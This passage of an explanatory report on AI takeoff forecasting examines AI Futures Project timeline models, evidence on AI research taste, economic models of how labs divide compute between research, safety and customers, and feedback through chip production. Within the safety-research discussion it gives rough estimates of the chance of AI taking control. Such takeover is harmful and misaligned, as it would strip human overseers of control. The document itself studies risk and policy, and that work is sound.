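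He trusted the simulation's estimate of when takeoff would start more than its estimate of how long takeoff would last. He also thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one input. The adjustment from five years to two is therefore a judgement about mechanisms missing from the simulation rather than a result of its equations.

### Sensitivity to task lengths

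METR has criticised the model for being too sensitive to the trend in time horizons. The modellers had to decide the length of coding task an AI must be able to complete before it could replace a company's engineers, and how quickly AI would reach that length. Nobody has a clear way to choose the required length. The values under discussion in December ranged from 3 to about 125 years of human work.

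The modellers also assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last, because they expected AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. When Kokotajlo assumed steady exponential growth instead, his simulated date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034.

The same assumption can change the length of takeoff. One reader reported that takeoff lasted 2.7 years when each doubling of the horizon was 10% easier than the last, and more than four years when every doubling was equally hard. To find out why, a member of the modelling team delayed the Automated Coder to around the beginning of 2040 in two ways. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both when the doublings were made harder and when the  
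trend started slower.

The main cause therefore seems to be the starting date. A takeoff that starts later takes longer because the company's computing is growing more slowly by then. The team member noted that changing the date of the Automated Coder also changes how gradually AI takes over coding tasks, but thought this effect was probably smaller. So METR's objection is mostly about dates, but an error in the date can lengthen the calculated takeoff by half.

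Takeoff's duration is most sensitive to how fast AI research taste improves. Takeoff can also take more than six and a half years if a shortage of computing power slows research badly, if unlimited coding labour adds little, or if the Automated Coder starts with poor research taste.

### The 2026 updates

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required task length from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

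Their median dates for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task moved earlier by a similar amount, about a year and a half. The new evidence therefore made their forecast takeoff earlier but not much shorter, although Kokotajlo also made small changes to other inputs that sped it up slightly. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder a little sooner than Lifland did but expert-level AI a little later, which implies a longer takeoff.

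*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reduced the model's dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. On those estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date in spring 2028.

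The evidence for the five-month figure is weak. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggest that the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times normal speed in seven months, so the gain above normal speed doubled about every two months. But the earlier survey covered only the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, and the later one was about an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly because he deferred to colleagues.

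All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence for those dates than three independent measurements would be. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland looked at one set of results before setting some of his inputs.

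Two changes in August affected the duration more directly. For one of them, the modellers began to simulate the time needed to train a new model with improved software, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant had barely changed their results, so the size of this effect depends on how a modeller represents training.

The other change made takeoff faster. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, based on early results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests research taste. He also raised his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7-fold to fourfold.

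If everything else in Lifland's December calculation stayed the same, each doubling of taste would now take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, uses estimates of 2.69 and 4.35, which would make each doubling about 8% shorter than the last when combined with Lifland's other inputs. Kokotajlo's values of 3 and 4 would make it 11% shorter. The three colleagues therefore disagree about taste enough to change whether successive doublings get longer or shorter.

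Halstead also adjusted his results by hand for what the simulation omits. To allow for faster chip production, he capped takeoff in each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. To allow for unknown delays, he gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months. His takeoff ends at expert-level AI, so it covers less progress than the takeoff to superintelligence.

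All the August forecasts apply to a world in which companies go as fast as they technically can and governments do not intervene to slow them. A commenter noted that Kokotajlo's median date for expert-level AI was then less than two and a half years away, which puts it within about a year of his date for the Automated Coder. The commenter added that Kokotajlo and Lifland were not converging, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

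### Evidence on AI research judgement

The AI Futures Project used results from P-Zero Research that were unpublished at the time. According to Halstead, the results suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. *TasteVal*, which is published, reports that the value of AI's choices on similar tasks doubles about every four months.

A rough conversion allows that trend to be compared with the model's threshold. The *TasteVal* multiplier doubles about three times a year. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, it doubles 4.9 times, so the multiplier doubles about 0.6 times for each doubling of effective compute. If that figure were used directly as *m*, it would be almost twice Lifland's December value for β.

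But *TasteVal* measures gains in computing efficiency, not in research speed. If cutting computing to a tenth leaves research 40% as fast, as Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed, doubling computing makes research only about 1.3 times as fast. Converted this way, the trend gives an *m* of about 0.25, which is below the threshold and almost the same as Lifland's December estimate. The available measurements therefore cannot show whether taste would sustain an explosion, even if the trend continues.

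Judging research that has no automatic score has proved harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

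The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, although it had matched experts on checkable tasks in P-Zero's early results. Good judgement on experiments with clear scores does not seem to carry over reliably to proposals whose value is harder to measure.

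Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions, choosing correctly in 69% of 74 such pairs. If those pairs are part of the 92, it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18, which would mean it was making a consistent mistake on proposals that answer the same question. Perhaps it gave too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted the question. Better instructions or training might correct such a mistake fairly quickly.

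GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although it and Opus 5 were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each score had a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the sample is too small to rank the models.

The test may also understate what both people and AI can do. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did very little reasoning and could not search the web. The correct answers are only researchers' opinions, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. *TastyBench* avoids expert opinion by ranking papers by how quickly they gather citations, but popular papers are not always the ones that speed up research.

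Evidence from ordinary work also suggests that AI is further ahead in engineering than in judgement. ptd (2026), in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that, compared with 2024, GPT-6.2 Astra helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher an extra, highly capable research engineer. OpenAI thus compares the gain to extra help with carrying out research, rather than to an extra lead scientist.

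Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These weaknesses are close to what the AI Futures Project means by poor taste.

If AI judgement on hard-to-check research continues to lag, an Automated Coder could arrive well before AI can replace the people who direct its work. The second stage would then make up a larger share of the takeoff, and its length would depend on how much AI progress requires that kind of judgement. Companies could shorten it by concentrating on improvements they can measure quickly, where AI judgement is already much stronger.

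## How a laboratory divides its computing power

An AI company has to divide its chips between running models for customers, capability research (training stronger models and testing new methods), and safety research. Chips that are serving customers can't help train the next model, so a company that expects AI to speed up its research has to choose between earning money and moving faster.

The economist Li Gan built a model of this choice and used it in four papers in October and November 2026. It covers the period from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability, *F*, on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. If a company has total computing power *K* and devotes a fraction *x* of it to capability research, capability grows at the rate

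$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

The productivity term φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to research computing. Gan sets it to a half, so quadrupling research computing doubles the pace. Total computing doubles every six months, the same rate at which Anthropic's spending on computing grew between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In the reference case, the company puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. With this split, takeoff lasts 18 months.

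Those 18 months are an input to the model. Gan scales φ so that the reference case takes exactly that long, so the model can show how much a different division of computing would lengthen or shorten takeoff, but it provides no evidence about how long takeoff will last. The AI Futures Project offered the figure "for the sake of example" in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. The group's published forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

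### Changing the research share

Suppose the company raises its research share from 50% to 80% by taking two thirds of the computing that serves its customers. Research now gets 1.6 times as much computing, which multiplies the pace by √1.6, or about 1.26. If total computing stayed fixed, takeoff would shorten from 18 months to 14.2.

The saving is smaller when total computing is growing, because a faster company reaches each level of capability earlier, when it has fewer chips. If computing doubles every six months, its contribution to the pace doubles every *D* = 6/ε months, and takeoff lasts

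$$T = D\,\log_2\!\left[1+\left(\frac{0.5}{x}\right)^{\varepsilon}\left(2^{18/D}-1\right)\right]$$

With ε at 0.5, *D* is 12 months, and takeoff lasts 15.5 months if the laboratory uses 80% of its computing power for research. If it uses only 25%, takeoff lasts 22.1 months, compared with 25.5 months if computing were fixed.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε. In each row, φ is scaled so that a 50% share still gives 18 months.

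| ε | Total computing | 80% for research | 25% for research | 10% for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Fixed | 15.6 months | 22.2 months | 29.2 months |
| 0.3 | Doubles every 6 months | 16.2 months | 20.9 months | 25.3 months |
| 0.5 | Fixed | 14.2 months | 25.5 months | 40.2 months |
| 0.5 | Doubles every 6 months | 15.5 months | 22.1 months | 28.2 months |
| 1 | Fixed | 11.3 months | 36 months | 90 months |
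| 1 | Doubles every 6 months | 14.6 months | 23.4 months | 31.0 months |

The effect of cutting research depends heavily on ε when computing power is fixed, but when computing power is growing, raising ε from 0.3 to 1 adds only two and a half months at a 25% share.

Gan explains this by pointing out that, in the model, halving the research share delays the end of takeoff by at most six months, whatever the value of ε. A company that waits six months has twice as many chips, so it can then follow the original path with half the research share. If it starts at once with half the share, it will finish no later than if it had waited. The limit would be a year if computing power doubled only once a year.

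### Evidence for ε

Gan assumes a value for ε without estimating it, and the available evidence is indirect. The typical guess in the *AI 2027* poll was that research would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power, which implies an ε of about 0.22. Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure of 60% implies 0.40. Redwood Research guesses that doubling the pace of research takes a fivefold gain from researchers, which implies an exponent of 0.43 for labour. The exponent for computing is then at most 0.57, because making both people and chips five times as fast should make progress five times as fast, and extra chips are no more useful than faster ones.

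In all these guesses, labour and computing are separate. But after the Automated Coder, the chips also run the AI systems that write the code, so taking chips away from research reduces both labour and experiments. If both shrink in proportion, ε equals the exponent for parallel work, which is 0.6 in Davidson and Houlden's median case. A reasonable middle value for ε is 0.5, but anything from about 0.2 to 0.6 is defensible.

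### How companies divide their computing now

The best recent figures come from Epoch AI's estimates and from the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 to go public. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, brings them together:

| Company and period | Share of spending on computing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters on research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half on research and development |
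| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 60% on research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 (company accounts) | At least 62% on everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (company accounts) | At least 73% on everything except paying customers |

The figures from Anthropic's accounts combine research with free users and the company's own everyday use of its models, so the true research share is lower by an unknown amount. All the figures measure money rather than chips. The two companies seem to have moved in opposite directions, OpenAI towards customers and Anthropic away from paying customers, so there is no sign of a general move towards research.

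Safety research gets much less. Anthropic estimates, based on rough labels, that it used about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years.

A company that already devotes most of its chips to research has less to gain from moving the rest. If takeoff would last 18 months at a company's current research share, raising that share to 95% would shorten it to 16.6 months for a company starting from 73% and to 14.6 months for one starting from 50%.

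### Revenue or research

In Gan's model, a company's total computing power grows at the same rate no matter how few customers it serves. But revenue helps pay for future chips, and Epoch AI attributes the speed of OpenAI's and Anthropic's expansion to both revenue and outside funding.

In the model, with ε at a half, raising the research share from 50% to 80% does not shorten takeoff if the lost revenue lengthens the doubling time of computing from six months to ten. A company that depended on sales to buy chips could plausibly slow by that much if it gave up two thirds of its customer computing.

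The slowdown would not come at once. According to Anthropic's filing, the company buys most of its computing under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. A company entering an 18-month takeoff would already have ordered many of the chips it would use, and investors might replace some of the lost revenue. The shorter a company expects takeoff to be, the less reason it has to keep serving customers. If it stops serving them and takeoff instead lasts many years, it will have given up revenue that could have paid for several more doublings of computing.

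Anthropic seems to lean towards research. It says demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply, and it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company values an extra unit of research computing above the revenue that unit would earn from customers. Better models also bring in more revenue later, so this preference doesn't show that the company is holding chips back for rapid self-improvement.

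Some computing that counts as customer service could also speed up research. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could train on records of its customers' conversations, or have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and send it back.

Competition gives companies another reason to favour research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize and are more likely to win it if they finish takeoff early. Their main reason for restraint is that a catastrophe at any one company would destroy the value of them all. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates.

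With two companies, each chooses to use 11% of its computing power for research, and takeoff lasts nearly 28 months. With three, the share rises to 50% and takeoff lasts 18 months. With four or five, the share reaches its upper limit of 95% and takeoff lasts 14.6 months.

Gan set the strength of the competition so that three companies would choose 50%, and the companies in the model get nothing from serving customers during takeoff, so these figures are not predictions of what companies will do. At that strength, raising the research share to 80% lets a company finish two and a half months earlier, which improves its odds against each rival by about a fifth.

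### Slowing takeoff by moving computing

If moving chips into research speeds up takeoff, a government could slow it by requiring companies to move some out of research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the effective share would be 10%. In Gan's model, with ε at a half, takeoff would then last about 28 months instead of 18.

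The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crossed a specified risk threshold, companies should have incentives to move computing power and staff from the dangerous activities to customer services, safety or making society more resilient.

One weakness the AI Futures Project sees in its own proposal is that a fixed research share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Gan's equation gives the same result. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% adds 4.1 months, but 3.7 of them come before capability reaches the halfway point. The second half lengthens only from 2.9 months to 3.3, because better models and more chips have made research much faster by then. In Gan's main scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in that second half.

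A company can increase safety research without lengthening takeoff if it takes the computing power from customers. Taking it from capability research delays the end of takeoff by about 0.11 months for each percentage point moved. Gan compares the two options by how much each reduces the risk of catastrophe for a given loss of services to customers. In his main scenario, taking computing power from customers reduces the risk more for the same loss if customers can use the chips that capability research frees when takeoff ends. Otherwise, taking it from capability research reduces the risk more.

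This result is much more sensitive to ε than the length of takeoff is. If ε is below 0.31, slowing research is the smaller loss regardless of what customers can use later. If ε is above 0.85, taking computing from customers is always the smaller loss. Several of the indirect estimates are close to the lower threshold. Slowing research is also always the smaller loss if research takes more than 64% of computing. Anthropic's figure of 73% exceeds that threshold, but its actual research share may not.

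The risk estimates in these calculations come mostly from the same worked example as the 18 months. In that example, the chance of AI taking control is 75% in a takeoff at full speed, and about 40% under regulation that limits each company's risk. Gan uses the second figure to estimate how well safety research works. In his model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to about 15% by taking it from customers cuts the risk from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if most of the extra work happens early. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates are much lower, at 5 to 10%.

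A government might want to promise both to cap monthly risk and to limit delay so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Gan finds that the government can guarantee both only if safety research is productive enough. With a risk cap of about 1.6% a month per company and a one-year limit on delay, safety research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as in his main scenario.

A plan that achieves both goals needs a productivity of 0.69. For the first year, the company uses all its computing for safety research. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of them and use the rest for safety. Takeoff ends after 30 months, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. But the company serves no customers throughout, so it is very hard to believe that its computing would keep doubling, as the plan assumes.

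### Rules for every company

In Gan's model of competition, one company slowing down alone changes little. Even if it almost stops capability research, its two rivals cut their research shares only from 50% to 35% and still finish in about 20 months. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects the accord not to slow the race.

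A shared rule has a much larger effect. The research share that maximises the companies' combined value is 0.06%, which lengthens takeoff to 69 months. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best share is 0.72%, and takeoff lasts about 48 months. If the rule can delay the end by no more than a year, the best share is 7.7%.

The most extreme of these results assumes that the same square-root law holds when research gets about 800 times less computing than in the reference case. With so little computing, researchers might be unable to train a frontier model. The effect of a one-year delay is easier to believe, because the cut in research computing is only about sixfold.

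### What happens during a pause

If companies keep adding chips, a complete pause in capability research delays the end of takeoff by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the Automated Coder and then returns to using 50% of its computing power for research. It now has four times as much computing power, so its research starts off twice as fast. The rest of takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end by only about five months.

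The same growth makes international agreements to pause AI harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a rival six months behind that agree to stop advancing AI while continuing safety research. If the rival secretly restarts, the leader needs time to notice and respond. The rival would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it restarted two years later, because it would have far more computing power by then.

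The shorter this time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Gan calculates that the agreement stops being worth the cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries instead commit to matching, verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China agreement.

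The exact dates depend on assumptions about how much each country would gain from cooperating or cheating. The pressure comes from the growth in computing, so an agreement that also limited the supply of new chips could last longer.

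## Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, and in Gan's model a company's computing power doubles on a set schedule. But AI could change how fast the supply of computing grows by designing better chips, helping to build more of them, and enlarging the economy that pays for both.

### Three loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops, which differ in how long each improvement takes to produce the next:

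| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Many months to put new technology into factories and make the chips | 65% | 6 |
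| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip plants, including mining | Years to build a plant | 80% | 5 |

They call these figures very rough, and the probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and chip plants, is the most likely to accelerate growth because the machines can copy themselves. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, so any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Estimates for chip technology rely on the historical record, in which each doubling of research has produced roughly five doublings of operations per dollar. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect fewer doublings from AI research, because AI would supply only the thinking, but probably still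 more than one.

Returns that high could matter within a few years. If hardware research has grown 5% a year for decades, the cumulative total equals about 20 years of research at today's rate. AI that raised the yearly amount tenfold would double the total in two years, giving chips 32 times the performance per dollar. With a parallel-work penalty (λ) of 0.6, and the returns adjusted to fit the same history, that improvement would take a little over four years. Without AI, it would take 14 years. The calculation assumes that the old returns continue and that physical experiments don't slow the work.

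Better chips also take longer than better software to have their full effect. New software can run on every chip a company already owns, while a new chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Suppose a company owns a million chips and buys another million over the next year. Doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the output of all two million chips, while doubling the speed of the new chips raises the combined output by only half. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Nvidia's AI chip revenue has been doubling about once a year, which suggests that it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Developers could shorten the wait by using a larger share of the new chips for training.

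AI will probably take over software research before chip research. AI companies can observe their own work and generate their own training data, while chip researchers work at other companies and pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship. Automatic feedback is also harder to get from hardware experiments because they happen in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

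Adding a feedback loop can only make progress faster. Combining software with chip technology raises the chance of acceleration to about 75%, and including chip production raises it to about 90%. But a takeoff that needs new chips or new factories is likely to be slower than one that software can sustain alone.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find three kinds of takeoff plausible. In a gradual takeoff, software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress, which starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up when chip production grows. In a bumpy takeoff, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and hardware later brings a second acceleration. In a rapid takeoff, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before progress has noticeably slowed.

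### Sectors that speed one another up

These loops strengthen one another, so together they can sustain acceleration even if none could alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which the loops are strong enough together. Its growth model contains a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips.

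In a second, economic feedback loop, AI raises output, which provides more money for research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A simplified example with two research sectors, software and hardware, shows how the pieces add up. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient software is, how much computing a dollar buys, and how many dollars go into chips. Suppose chip spending is a constant share of output, and let *f* be the share of tasks that AI does in software research (*S*), hardware research (*H*) and the production of everything else (*Y*). If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is 1, a 1% increase in AI labour eventually leads to a further increase of *F*%, where

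$$F = r_S f_S + r_H f_H + f_Y$$

Progress keeps accelerating if *F* is above 1. With full automation and only the software term, this reduces to the earlier condition that *r* must exceed 1.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 for software and 5 for hardware, as in the historical record. AI does all of the software research and 5% of the hardware research. A 10% increase in AI labour eventually makes software 8% better. It also raises hardware research effort by 0.5%, which makes chips 2.5% better. AI labour therefore rises by another 10.5%, slightly more than the original 10%. If only software improved, the successive increases would be 10%, 8% and 6.4%, and would keep shrinking toward zero.

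| Assumptions | Software | Hardware | Output | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does only software research | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| AI also does 5% of hardware research | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.05 |
| AI also does 5% of other work | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| The same, with hardware returns of 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with hardware returns of 5 and software returns of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

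Automating a small amount of hardware research can be enough to make progress accelerate because the returns in hardware have been so high, so this result may not hold if those returns fall as chips approach physical limits. The sum also doesn't show how quickly progress would accelerate, because chip improvements may take years to feed back into research, while software improvements take months.

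Bottlenecks make the condition harder to meet. If hardware research obeyed Amdahl's law, automating 5% of it would increase its output by at most 5.3%. Hardware would soon stop contributing to the acceleration unless AI kept taking over more of the work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

### What a singularity within six years means

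Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with inputs based on trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity in this mathematical sense is a date at which a quantity becomes infinite. It requires doubling times that keep getting shorter, as in the accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's toy example, so even fast exponential growth never produces one.

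Suppose a technology starts out growing at 100% a year, compounded continuously, and its growth rate rises by about 12% with every doubling. After *t* years it has improved by a factor of

$$A(t) = \left(1-\frac{t}{6}\right)^{-6}$$

which becomes infinite at six years. This is a much simpler process than the one in the simulation, but it shows how a singularity approaches:

| Time since the start | Improvement at a steady 100% a year | Improvement with accelerating growth |
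|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20-fold | 64-fold |
| 5 years | 150-fold | 47,000-fold |
| 5.5 years | 240-fold | 3 million-fold |
| 5.9 years | 370-fold | 47 billion-fold |

For most of the six years, the technology improves at an extraordinary but conceivable rate. At 5.9 years it is doubling every four days, much less time than it takes to train a frontier model today, let alone build a chip plant. Physical limits and fixed delays would prevent the final stage.

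The duration of a takeoff therefore depends on the size of the gap to be closed, not just on the date of the singularity. Every finite gap closes before that date. In this example, the technology improves 10,000-fold in 4.7 years, compared with 9.2 years if growth stayed at its initial rate.

The six-year figure is also conditional on full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Both are inputs to the simulation, so it doesn't estimate when either will happen. The result is more useful as evidence that, given past trends in AI progress, modest automation outside software could be enough to keep a takeoff accelerating.

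### How GATE divides an economy's output

The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues takes the amount of automation as given. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, automation depends on how much society invests. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, new chips, other equipment, hardware research and software research. The planner chooses whatever gives households the most valuable consumption over time, giving less weight to future consumption. The planner also splits computing between training, which lets AI do more kinds of work, and running AI systems, which provides more "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already do.

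Because the potential returns are so high, the planner moves money out of ordinary equipment and into chips, chip plants and data centres long before AI produces much. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all of their work would capture much of that value, so getting it sooner would justify a very large investment.

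With *GATE*'s standard settings, the world economy grows more than 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and more than 30% a year once it can do 50% to 70%. Growth has recently averaged about 3%. Even under conservative assumptions about research, *GATE* projects that the world will have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe all of this themselves. The standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles:

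- AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% around full automation. The first two together reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to around 15%.

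Actual investment is far lower. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large, but they suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may see problems that *GATE* leaves out. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on their assumptions and doesn't present them as its own forecasts.

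Some of the omissions make *GATE* too aggressive. It assumes AI can replace people in every task without robots, and it leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology. But it also omits one of the main sources of a fast takeoff. It measures research effort by spending, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. In *GATE*, software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grows by something like 1,000% in the same year. The model therefore includes the economic feedback in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model but cannot produce the usual kind of software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves quickly while the economy changes little.

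### How long new hardware takes

In *GATE*, expanding faster costs more. If *u* is the amount of computing added each year as a multiple of the existing stock, the average price of the new computing rises above its normal level by a factor of

$$\frac{(1+au)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a u}$$

Here *a* sets how quickly bottlenecks appear and χ how sharply they raise costs. With *a* at one year and χ at 3, chosen for illustration, adding as much computing each year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding three times as much costs seven times the normal price. In this model, a rich enough investor can pay to avoid delay, which helps explain why the planner starts investing so heavily at once. A real chip plant also takes a minimum time to build, whatever the budget.

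TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". The *GATE* paper cites an earlier estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to the start of production. On Wei's figures, a plant that TSMC started building on the day AI research became fully automated would take three to five years to reach full output.

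Demand for chips already exceeds what TSMC can make. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, quotes TSMC's Wei as saying in June that demand had "outstripped what we can supply". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports that TSMC's investment for 2026 was heading towards $64 billion amid shortages of manufacturing tools. In April, the company had expected to spend at most $56 billion. A rapid increase in spending can therefore run into shortages at TSMC's suppliers.

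TSMC can shorten some of the delay. According to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026), the company announced in October a plant for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. It expects production to start in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement, though planning may have begun earlier. Its 3-nanometre plant in Arizona is ahead of schedule and should start production in the third quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting some older production lines to the same process, which adds capacity sooner but leaves less for other chips.

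Finished chips also need data centres with power, cooling and fast networks, and a shortage of any of these could leave chips unused. In April 2026, chips themselves seemed to be the tightest limit. An analyst on TSMC's earnings call said that the company's customers still described the supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, as their biggest constraint. If AI made chip production much faster, power and construction could become the tightest limits instead.

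AI companies could get more computing power before any new plants open. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Taking over the rest would give them three to five times as much, equal to about a year and a half of growth in chip sales at the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year. They could do this only once, and other companies would have to give up their chips.

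### What hardware adds to a takeoff

These delays mean that AI-built chip plants can contribute almost nothing to the fastest takeoffs. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software improvements produce three years of progress in about seven months. No plant started at full automation would be producing chips by then, and few AI-designed chips would be in use. The stock of chips would still grow as plants already under construction began production, but companies would have largely determined the rate of growth years before.

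Hardware matters more if software progress slows before AI reaches the end point. Suppose a takeoff requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and software supplies three of them in the first year before reaching its limit. With a fixed stock of chips, the takeoff would stop there. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the other three orders would take 7.5 years. If AI doubled the number of orders of magnitude gained per year after a three-year delay, they would take 5.3 years in total. In both cases, the second half of the takeoff would take more than five times as long as the first.

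## What separates conservative from aggressive estimates

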